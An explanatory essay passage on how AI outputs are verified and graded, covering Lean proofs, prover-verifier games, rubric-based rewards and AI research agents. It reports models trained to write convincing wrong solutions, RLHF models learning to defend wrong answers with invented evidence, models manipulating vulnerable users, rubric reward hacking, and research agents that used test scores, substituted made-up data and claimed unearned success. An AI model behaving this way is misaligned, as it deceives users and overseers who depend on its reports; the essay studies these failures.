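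Much of the reaction to OpenAI's proofs follows Thurston. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of the subject, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The Association for Human Mathematics described the release of more than 700 files at once as a show of power rather than scholarship. Tao shared the group's statement, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*.

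Hindustan Times reported that mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting in London in late October complained that AI companies were publishing papers almost impenetrable to human minds. Kevin Buzzard, a leading expert on Lean, told the meeting that the companies were doing only one part of the job. A few days earlier, OpenAI had announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, a mathematical framework that underlies much of physics, but it did not publish the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof and first wants to be convinced that it is correct.

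One could object that people have never understood most of the proofs they rely on, and that a Lean certificate is an improvement on current practice. Few mathematicians have read all the papers their own work depends on, and Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal told Live Science that some famous papers were wrong because of small problems of language.

The objection is right about correctness. People can also endorse Lean's general standard in the full sense, because they know why a proof that follows its rules is a good reason to believe the theorem, whereas a doctor using the pneumonia classifier had only its track record to go on. But people can endorse the standard without understanding a particular proof, and Thurston was worried about particular proofs. If a theorem's only proof is 1,000 pages of steps that nobody can summarise, mathematicians can use the theorem, but they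 learn little from the proof about what to try next.

### Training a verifier against a model that cheats

Hardly any reasoning outside mathematics has a Lean version, and most people would prefer a readable solution even when it does. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, replaced the fixed program with a verifier that learns. In their game, a large language model, the *prover*, writes solutions to grade-school maths problems, and a much smaller model estimates whether each solution is correct. The prover plays two roles, depending on its instructions. As the "helpful" prover it should write correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and as the "sneaky" prover it should write convincing solutions that are wrong. Each round goes like this:

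1. The researchers train a fresh verifier on solutions from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct and half wrong. They know the right answers, so they can tell it which are which.
2. They train the prover in both roles by reinforcement learning against this verifier.
3. They add the new prover's solutions, including the ones that fooled the verifier, to the training data for the next verifier.

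The reward in the second step works as follows. The verifier gives each solution a score V, and the researchers subtract the average score for that problem and role. Call the result V′. If V′ is positive, the prover gets V′ when the solution suits its role and −V′ when it doesn't. If V′ is zero or negative, the prover gets −1 either way. Here are some examples:

| V′ | Helpful, correct | Helpful, wrong | Sneaky, correct | Sneaky, wrong |
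|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| 0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover thus loses more for a correct solution that the verifier finds unconvincing (−1) than for a mildly convincing wrong one (−0.2). A version that put correctness first worked less well. The researchers suspect this was because the two roles soon developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without looking for mistakes. That would be the same kind of shortcut as using the grain in the pneumonia X-rays. With the reward in the table, a small program could easily distinguish the two roles by the end of the first round, but in the last round it did little better than chance.

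The verifier improved over the rounds. An early version gave a high score to a "solution" that discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and whether the seller had a plan. Later, the sneaky prover had to be subtler. In one problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The sneaky solution's only error is giving 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounds up to 4 gallons instead of 3, and concludes that each flatmate pays $100 instead of $75.

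The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked when the verifier's earlier training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. When it had used only a ten-thousandth as much, the prover's solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, perhaps because the sneaky prover could too easily anticipate its mistakes. The researchers caution that better settings might have helped in both cases.

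### What human judges made of the solutions

The verifier was meant to substitute for a human judge, so Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 people to judge solutions in at most 45 seconds each. They collected almost 16,000 judgements, excluding those from four people who did no better than chance. For comparison, they also trained a prover only to get correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, included several ways of solving the same problem and eventually became largely unintelligible. The judges were slower and less accurate with them than with the original model's solutions. With the helpful prover, the judges became faster and more accurate over successive rounds. By the end, they found its solutions about as easy to judge as the original model's, though it solved many more of the problems.

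In the experiment, the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, while the prover trained only for correct answers solved about 80%, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*.

They also report that sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge as training went on. If so, the small verifier and the human judges shared some weaknesses. But this finding comes from a pilot study with ten judges, who saw the rounds in order over about a month and may have learned or become tired. The researchers call it potentially flawed. The main test is better evidence, though it used easy problems and measured only whether people could judge a solution quickly.

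Within those limits, the result is encouraging. The prover's solutions convinced the verifier, were correct more often than before, and were clear enough for people to judge. The researchers never specified what makes a solution easy to follow. But the prover had been trained on many human solutions, and much of its success may have come from staying close to them.

### Translating a finished answer

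Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the tax arose partly because the prover had to solve the problem and explain the solution in the same text. A model may need messy notes to find an answer, but their prover had to show its notes to the verifier. They suggested having one model solve the problem and another write up the solution.

Kim and Lee built a system of this kind. They first trained a *solver* only for correct answers and then fixed it. A *translator* rewrites the solver's solution for a small verifier and has to keep the solver's final answer. A sneaky translator, which knows the right answer, tries to argue for a wrong one. These were the scores on 1,024 test problems:

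| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| The older game, as Kim and Lee reimplemented it | 22.3% |

The loss of accuracy nearly disappeared, but this follows almost directly from the rule that the translator must repeat the solver's answer. The translator did so 99.8% of the time, so the two could hardly differ in accuracy. Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but did not test whether people found them easier to check. The older game's low score also calls for caution. Kim and Lee's version of that game left no room for reasoning before the written proof, which they mention as another possible cause of the loss. Its score of 22.3% is also far below the 60% that the original reached with a stronger model.

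The translator also has to keep the solver's wrong answers, a problem the helpful prover did not have. The solver is wrong on 43% of the test problems. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that the translator's role in these cases, like the sneaky translator's, is to trick the verifier into accepting a wrong answer. Whether that answer is accepted then depends on the verifier.

Kim and Lee call the translator "faithful" only in the sense that its final answer matches the solver's. The translator may supply a tidy derivation even if the solver guessed the answer or took it from a hint. Like a chain of thought that leaves out a hint, such a derivation does little harm in a maths problem but could matter a great deal in a medical recommendation.

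### When the verifier is a person

Developers often train language models on human ratings, or on a program that predicts them. The verifier is then in effect a person, usually someone with a few minutes and no access to the right answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested how this training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), affects a model's answers. The models answered questions about a long text and wrote programs. People judged the answers the models gave before and after the training, with a time limit of three to ten minutes, and the researchers compared these judgements with the correct ones.

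After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs. The models had learned to defend wrong answers about a text with selected or invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests a person would run, even when they failed in other cases.

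Some invented numbers show how approval can rise without any gain in correctness. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and raters accept 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. They approve

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%

of all answers. If training raises the acceptance of wrong answers to 60%, approval goes up to 70%, though still only half the answers are right. Among the approved answers, the share that are wrong rises from 33% to 43%.

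Nobody told these models to deceive anyone. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that can detect models deliberately trained to behave badly, but it did not work on these models.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed.

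Training a model to persuade doesn't always make its judges less accurate. In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, which Kirchner and colleagues mention, models trained only to be persuasive helped non-expert judges find the right answer. Two models argued for different answers, so each could help its own case by exposing the other's mistakes. Other debate experiments have had mixed results. In one, debate between people did not help judges who were short of time.

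The raters in Wen's study had no opponent to point out mistakes, and unlike the small verifier in Kirchner's game, they were not trained on the arguments that had fooled them. Both studies also depended on knowing the right answers. Without them, Wen and colleagues could not have seen that approval had risen but correctness had not. A developer with only the ratings would have concluded that the model was getting better.

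## Language models that write their own grading criteria

Developers can't check a model's medical advice with Lean, and there is often no single right answer to compare it with. Human raters are slow, and trained models can mislead them. Developers therefore often have one language model grade another's answers against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. People would take a long time to write a rubric for each of thousands of questions, so models now write many of the rubrics.

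When a language model writes a rubric, people can read its criteria without searching the network for them, as researchers did with AlphaZero. But the model may not actually grade by those criteria, and people may not agree with them.

### How DeepSeek trained a model to write principles

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, introduced *Self-Principled Critique Tuning*. A model trained this way reads a question and one or more answers, writes principles for judging answers to that question, criticises each answer by those principles, and gives each a score from 1 to 10.

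Without training, such principles did little good. On a set of difficult chat questions, GPT-4o picked the better answer 76.1% of the time with no principles and 75.9% with its own. When the researchers kept only principles that had led to the right choice, accuracy rose to 77.8%. (Some gain was to be expected, since the filter used the known choices.) The training tries to make the model produce the useful principles by itself:

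1. The researchers collect questions with several answers and a label showing which answer is best.
2. The model writes principles, criticisms and scores several times for each question. For some attempts, the prompt reveals the best answer.
3. The researchers discard attempts that don't give the best answer the top score, along with questions that the model always gets right unaided. They train the model to imitate the rest.
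4. The model then practises by reinforcement learning, using GRPO. It earns +1 if the best answer scores higher than every other answer, and −1 otherwise.

If answer A is labeled as better than answer B, the model gets a reward of +1 for scoring A 7 and B 5, but −1 for scoring both 6. After training, the model can also judge the same answers repeatedly with different principles and add up the scores.

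The finished 27-billion-parameter model averaged 69.9% across four benchmark scores. A version trained without principles got 67.5%, so writing principles added 2.4 points. With 32 sets of principles per question, the average rose to 71.0%, and to 72.8% when a second model filtered out poor attempts.

### What the model learns and what people supply

The model learns which principles to write for each question and how to apply them. Human judgement influences what it learns through the labels, which come from preference datasets, and through the text where it first learned words like "accurate" and "helpful".

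Nobody grades the principles themselves, so training rewards a principle whenever the scores come out right. In the same way, R1-Zero's training rewarded a false step in its reasoning if the final answer was correct. If the labelers tended to choose longer answers, training would reward the principle "a thorough answer is better", whether or not they cared about thoroughness.

Judges trained on verdicts often give poor reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared models' criticisms with human ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro combined a correct preference with a flawed criticism 26.1% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 33.6%, and a small model trained as a judge 44.2%. In mathematics, by contrast, correct answers hardly ever came with invalid reasoning.

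One remedy is for people to supply reasons as well as verdicts. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies a reward for the right verdict by a reward for matching human reasons, so a judge that is completely wrong on either gets no reward. This makes the judge's reasons more like ours but leaves less room for it to find its own.

### Rubrics as rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train the model that answers the questions, whereas DeepSeek's method trains the judge. For each medical or scientific question, a strong language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each "essential", "important", "optional" or "pitfall". A judge model, GPT-4o mini, then graded the answers of a smaller model, which trained on these grades with GRPO.

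In one version, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

r = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

The researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which they worded positively (for example, "the response avoids misinformation"). In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. This version did better overall, but it doesn't show how much each criterion counted.

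They tested the single-score version on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors:

| How the judge scored answers during training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 23.9% |
| No rubric, but a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Machine-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |
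| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Machine-written rubrics were about as good for training as human ones, as long as the model that wrote them had seen a reference answer. Much of the medical standard seems to have come from that answer. The scores also warrant some caution because GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and the final test.

### Principles recovered from human choices

People can also supply only their choices and let a model work out the principles behind them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) starts with pairs of answers and a record of which answer people preferred. A language model suggests principles that might explain the choices. The method groups similar suggestions, keeps one from each group, tests these and discards those that do poorly. The remaining principles form a short list called a constitution. Its score is the percentage of the original choices that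 a language model reproduces when following it.

The constitution can reveal biases that the people who made the choices never mentioned. But even if it reproduces a high percentage of their choices, it may not contain their reasons. If the more complete answer in a dataset is nearly always the longer one, "prefer complete answers" and "prefer long answers" will reproduce the choices about equally well, just as "green" and "grue" fit the same observations before 2030.

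### Rubrics that change during training

Gunjal and colleagues fixed their rubrics before training began. *EvoRubrics* (2026) argues that a fixed rubric may be too strict at first, so every answer gets a similarly low score and the model has little to learn from. It trains the rubric writer and the answering model together so that the criteria become finer as the answers improve, and reports more stable rewards and consistent gains over fixed rubrics.

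*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) balances training between the two models according to how informative the rewards are. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) also shows the model information such as a rubric during training and teaches it to answer just as well without that information.

An informative criterion separates good answers from bad, but a criterion can separate answers without measuring anything important. Suppose that of 16 answers, 8 use headings and 15 avoid recommending a dangerous dose. The criterion about headings distinguishes 64 of the 120 pairs of answers, and the one about the dose distinguishes only 15. A rubric writer rewarded only for telling answers apart would choose the criterion about headings.

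*ARCO* (2026) trains agents that complete a task in several steps, together with an evaluator that writes a rubric and scores each step. Nobody labels individual steps as good or bad, so the evaluator has to learn which ones deserve credit. Its scores must add up to the outcome of the whole task. If a four-step task succeeds and success counts as 1, the scores might be 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

ARCO's rubrics stay readable only because the developers penalise the evaluator for drifting from the language it started with. Without that penalty, the rubrics could degenerate into meaningless tokens that happen to produce the right totals. R1's developers likewise had to add a language bonus to keep its output readable.

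### Whether people agree with machine-written criteria

For *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), annotators wrote yes-or-no criteria for questions without seeing any answers. The researchers then asked language models to pick the better of two answers in 1,147 pairs, chosen to be hard to judge by appearance. The worse answer might be longer, for example, or more confident in tone. These are some of the results, in per cent correct:

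| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Replacing a model's own rubric with a human one added 22 to 28 points for every judge tested. Five methods of writing rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and most of the criteria they produced did not match any human criterion. Generating more rubrics or revising them repeatedly did not help.

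In one case, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years and gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to point out that the rate was missing and ask for it. The machine-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed a rate of 3%. The rubrics differ on whether the user has given enough information to support a figure, which is a difference in standards of evidence.

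The gap is probably smaller for ordinary questions, because the researchers chose pairs in which appearances mislead. It may also be temporary. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports a method that narrowed it from 24.1 points to 0.3 on the same benchmark. Human rubrics were still better on safety, where they captured rare distinctions such as when to refuse a request. Even when human and model rubrics are equally accurate, their criteria may differ.

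In medicine, models and clinicians can reach the same verdict for different reasons. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), both judged whether a chatbot's answers were complete. When both called an answer incomplete, only 24.6% of model–clinician pairs cited the same core omission, and 30.2% cited entirely different concerns. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models writing rubrics without examples missed the clinically grounded criteria that appear in human-written rubrics.

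Other studies found much more agreement. In *R2-Write* (2026), three experts reviewed models' rubric-based evaluations of creative writing and reports, and agreed with 90.3% of them. These experts saw the finished scores and reasons, while Zhang's annotators wrote their criteria independently. People may approve of a criterion they read even if they wouldn't have thought of it themselves. The experts' agreement is therefore only weak evidence that they endorse the models' criteria, because a reviewer can easily overlook what a list leaves out.

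### Whether the criteria determine the score

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge grades by its rubric. They trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criteria alone, and it did better than chance. Some criteria, such as naming the exact dose of a drug, are harder to meet than others, so the classifier could beat chance even if the judge takes the answers into account.

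Their next experiments are more worrying. They kept the rubric but replaced an answer that met a criterion with one that violated it, and the verdict changed as it should in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they instead kept the answer and reversed the criterion, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. Random verdicts would have changed about half the time, but the judge mostly gave the same verdict even after the criterion was reversed.

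Some of those unchanged verdicts may have been correct. If the criterion is "tells the patient to stop taking the drug" and its reverse is "tells the patient to keep taking the drug", an answer that never mentions the drug fails both. The judge was also a small model from 2024, and another small model wrote the reversed criteria.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) kept the answers and judges fixed and compared hand-written rubrics with machine-written ones. The rubric's content affected strictness more than the choice of judge did, and the extra strictness came from requirements irrelevant to the task. The judge's explanation may not reveal whether a particular criterion mattered, so a reader who wants to know has to change the criterion and see whether the verdict changes.

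Even with a good rubric, a judge may apply its own priorities. In one of Zhang's cases, the task was to write about a real NFL quarterback in screenplay format, and both requirements were compulsory. The judge noted that neither answer named one, then chose the answer that met four of the five criteria.

### A readable rubric with weights nobody would endorse

Adding up criteria can cause trouble even when the judge applies every one of them correctly. Suppose a 58-year-old man writes that he has had crushing chest pain for 20 minutes and asks what to take for heartburn. This invented rubric uses the weights from *Rubrics as Rewards*:

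| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Says it could be a heart attack | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how heartburn differs from heart pain | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Asks about other symptoms | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Asks about his medicines and past illnesses | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Lists common triggers of heartburn | 0.3 | No | Yes |
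| Suggests a check-up with his doctor | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids false statements | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |

Answer A reads, in full, "This could be a heart attack. Call an ambulance now." It scores 2.6 out of 5.3, or 0.49. Answer B, a long and accurate essay that never mentions an ambulance, scores 4.3 out of 5.3, or 0.81. GRPO would make answers like B more common.

Anyone can read and apply these criteria, and each is sensible enough by itself. Giving the ambulance the largest weight also seems reasonable, but an answer that leaves it out can still make up for the omission by asking two routine questions, which are worth 1.4 points together. A doctor would not accept that trade. As in Rudner's argument, the weights reflect a judgment about how bad each mistake would be.

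For A to beat B, the ambulance criterion would need a weight above 2.7, and a higher one if someone added more criteria that only B meets. Giving zero to any answer that leaves the ambulance out would be safer. This rubric would then rank A above B, though a person would still have to decide which criteria should be handled this way.

### Higher scores for worse answers

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) shows that models learn to exploit rubrics. The researchers trained models with either a weak or a strong judge and checked the results with a panel of three stronger models.

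The weak judge was GPT-4o mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used. During medical training, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to get credit. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of the weak judge's new credits at first and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error for both judges was to accept an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

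Training with a strong judge solved only part of the problem. The panel preferred the medical model trained this way to the untrained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

One possible reason is that criteria rewarding an answer for containing something made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria penalising errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that their analysis doesn't prove this imbalance was the cause. Their judges of overall quality were also models, so human readers might have been more forgiving of the longer answers.

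*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same problem in medical consultations. Training raised the score for coverage by 5 points, while appropriateness fell by 28, to less than half its starting level. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that some parts of the score systematically fall as the total rises. They suggest comparing answers separately on each aspect of quality, so that a model can't win just by doing well on the aspects with the most criteria.

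### People's criteria change as they grade

All these comparisons assume a fixed human standard that a machine either matches or doesn't. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals who build products with language models try to write down their standards. Most were checking how well a model had picked out the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. A tool suggested criteria. The participants edited them and marked individual outputs as good or bad.

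Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggestions reflected what they wanted. But their criteria changed as they graded, which the researchers call *criteria drift*. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and some also reinterpreted the criteria they had. Two at first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most of the entities were proper nouns.

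Participants could also mean different things by the same words. All of them wanted no hashtags in the output, but one meant that the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, and another meant that it should write "Nike" without the symbol. The tool gave both the same test, which looked for the hashtag character and suited only the second participant.

This was a small study of one task, in sessions of about an hour, and people's criteria might stop changing after more grading. The results still make it doubtful that people have a complete list of criteria for a machine to copy. They need criteria to judge examples, but they have to judge examples to find out what their criteria are. Goodman described the same back-and-forth between rules and the inferences we accept.

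Some of the drift may be real learning about what makes an answer good. But the participants who relaxed the rule about proper nouns did so after seeing what the model produced, so they may have lowered their standard to fit it. We can't tell which happened from their grades. Zhang's annotators avoided this danger by writing their criteria before they saw any answers, but that meant they couldn't use what the answers might have taught them.

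## AI research agents and the standards of science

Scientists, like the people in Shankar's study, work partly by standards they have never written down. A statistics course can teach the explicit standards, such as significance tests, control groups and rules about what a paper must report. Scientists also need to know which results to distrust, which assumption to blame when a prediction fails, and when to give up on an idea. Young researchers mostly learn this by working with experienced ones.

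A research agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run code, search the web and keep working for hours or days. Some agents now form hypotheses, run experiments and write papers. They learned from a great deal of human science, but it is unclear how fully they have absorbed human standards of justification.

### Rules that an agent can be told

A single sentence naming a significance level can change how often an AI agent claims success. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave four agents simulated financial data. Each could choose a forecasting model and then had to say whether it would beat a simple benchmark, the average of past returns. When the data contained no real effect, all four produced false positives more often than a conventional statistical test. Adding a sentence that named a 5% significance level reduced false positives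 for the three commercial agents, but they also missed more real effects.

That is the trade Rudner described. Without the sentence the agents still applied some threshold, but nobody had chosen it.

Other explicit rules are harder to pass on. For over a decade, Brian Wansink's laboratory at Cornell produced popular findings about eating, such as that larger plates make people overeat, before the results were discredited. Such cases made scientists worry about *p-hacking*, trying many analyses and reporting only the one that worked. The usual safeguard is preregistration, in which researchers commit to a plan before they collect the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that this fails when the analysis consists of running a language model. The model is always available, so a researcher can try fifty versions of the analysis in private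 and then register the best one. The paper proposes registering the analysis for the next model, which nobody can run yet.

### Choosing which results to report

Machine learning has a similar rule about test data. Researchers develop a method on one part of their data and reserve another part, the test set, for a single final check. Suppose five methods each have a true accuracy of 70%, and somebody tries each on 100 test examples. The highest of the five scores will be about 75% on average by luck alone, so a paper that reports only that score will overstate the method's accuracy by about five points on average.

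Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, checked whether two open-source systems follow this rule. They took sets of five candidate experiments that ranked the same way on every measure. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best results in development had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have gone on choosing as before. These are the choices in 200 trials per condition, in per cent:

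| System | Best in development, original scores | Best in development, reversed scores | Worst in development, original scores | Worst in development, reversed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5 | 43.5 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82.0 | 31.5 | 0.0 | 49.0 |

The people who built these systems are partly to blame, because they gave the selection step access to the test scores. Neither system trained on the test data, but both sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data they had made up, and they did not always say so in their papers. In one run, The AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 100%, even though the researchers had flipped 30% of the labels at random and a legitimate score could hardly exceed 70%.

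A reader of the finished paper would be unlikely to notice such faults. When Luo and colleagues had a language model look for them, it was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, no better than guessing, and 74% of the time with the logs and code.

Other papers also describe unreliable reports by agents. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks although none passed verification. The problem went away only when the developers built checks into the software. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected. It also warns that nearly all such figures rest on judgments by expert reviewers or a single language model, and that no known study has checked these judgments claim by claim against those of blinded humans.

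### Whether agents use the evidence they collect

An AI agent can report its results honestly and still have reasoned badly. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks in eight domains. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to infer the answer from evidence, such as identifying the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents and watching what happens.

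The researchers then had a language model label the steps in a sample of the agents' working records as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and mark how the steps depended on each other. On 25 records that people also labelled, the model agreed with them 95.7% of the time, slightly more than the people agreed with each other. The results were:

| Pattern | Share of records |
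|---|---|
| The agent collected evidence and went on without using it | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| It never updated a belief | 71% |
| It revised a belief after a refutation | 26% |
| It brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

The 68% figure is the share of records in which the agent ignored some evidence, not the share of evidence ignored. If each record contained 22 results, an agent that overlooks one result in twenty would overlook at least one in 68% of records. An agent whose first hypothesis is correct has no reason to revise it. The written record may also leave out some of the agent's reasoning, as chains of thought do. The models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) are no longer the best available.

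The agents' pattern of reasoning hardly varied with the task. They identified ions in much the same way as they ran routine simulations, though a chemist would approach the two differently. Changing the software around the model also made little difference. On the detective tasks, showing the agent the opening steps of a successful attempt did not help, and it improved only when it received nearly the whole solution.

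*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) had more success with the form of an agent's reasoning. An agent that only planned its work moved from hypotheses to tests to evidence and back to new hypotheses, without ever stating a belief and revising it. The researchers then gave it a written protocol that required it to cite a particular piece of evidence for every change of belief. The agent followed the protocol and revised its beliefs both up and down. So developers can get an agent to keep a notebook like a careful scientist's, but the notebook doesn't establish that the cited evidence caused the changes of belief. Testing that requires changing the evidence and checking whether the agent's beliefs change too.

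Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested AI agents on 18 questions about gene activity in single cells. For each question, they made one version of the data without the crucial evidence and another in which that evidence pointed to a different answer. One question was which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels. The researchers deleted that gene, PECAM1, from the data. In one run, the agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing and gave it as the answer anyway.

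The Claude agents, which were recent models including Claude Opus 5.5, answered 95% of the original questions correctly, but they also got 83% right with no data. When the evidence was reversed, they followed it in 61% of runs. Only 41% of runs met all three conditions: the agent answered the original question correctly, reacted when the evidence disappeared, and followed the evidence when it was reversed.

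Most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned that the data conflicted with it, as a biologist would have. One could still defend keeping the answer. A biologist who is 99% sure that PECAM1 marks these cells, and who sees data that would be 20 times as likely if she were wrong, should still be 83% sure. Distrusting a surprising result is also part of the tacit skill that agents are said to lack.

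The researchers also replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. The agents' accuracy without the data fell from 87% to 27%, while their accuracy with the data barely changed. They followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. The agents could evidently analyse the data, but what they remembered about the genes seems to have interfered.

The benchmark makes this worse because its answer key does not change with the data. A run that follows the reversed evidence nearly always scores below one that ignores it, and language models acting as judges made the same mistake when given the same key. Training an agent on these scores would reward it for remembering the answer, regardless of how well it used the data.

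### Two papers that the original authors rejected

Agents are hard to test on real research questions because, unlike benchmark questions, these have no known answers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each question went to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed what the agents wrote.

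One question was whether a language model's personality breaks down into separate traits that people can control by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a certain type of prediction model has become less accurate on new data.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. (People stepped in to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline and ask for a clearer rewrite.) The reviewers found the agents' initial hypotheses sensible and close to their own early ideas. But they gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Their criticisms, together with what the agents' logs revealed, fall into two groups:

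| Failures of execution | Failures of judgement |
|---|---|
| Both papers exceeded the page limit | Small, hand-made or artificial datasets |
| The writing was dense and hard to follow | Personality traits picked by hand, with no principle behind the choice |
| One paper had almost no figures | A measure of success that may have been circular |
| One described its own method differently in the text and the appendix | A sweeping conclusion from a few failed attempts |

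A good editor could fix most of the problems in the left-hand column in a day, but those in the right-hand column would have ruined the papers however well they were written. One example is the circular measure. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, such as formality, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list of words associated with it, so a model that had only picked up the vocabulary would still appear to have the trait.

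The sweeping conclusion came from the alarm paper, where the agent tried several signals from inside the prediction model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. One reviewer called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". How strongly failed attempts support such a conclusion depends on how good the attempts were, which an expert has a sense of. Suppose there is an even chance that a useful signal exists, and the agent makes six independent attempts to find it. If each attempt would have a 20% chance of finding an existing signal, six failures lower the probability that one exists only to 21%. If each would have an 80% chance, six failures lower it to less than 0.01%.

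The personality paper shows how hard it can be to tell why a prediction failed. The agent had planned to show that trained traits would carry over to behaviour it had not trained, but it dropped the idea after an early test found no sign of this. Its reviewer thought the training texts were largely at fault, because they were small and poorly justified and the harmful behaviour the agent was looking for is hard to bring out in any case. The result alone doesn't show whether the hypothesis was wrong or the texts were inadequate.

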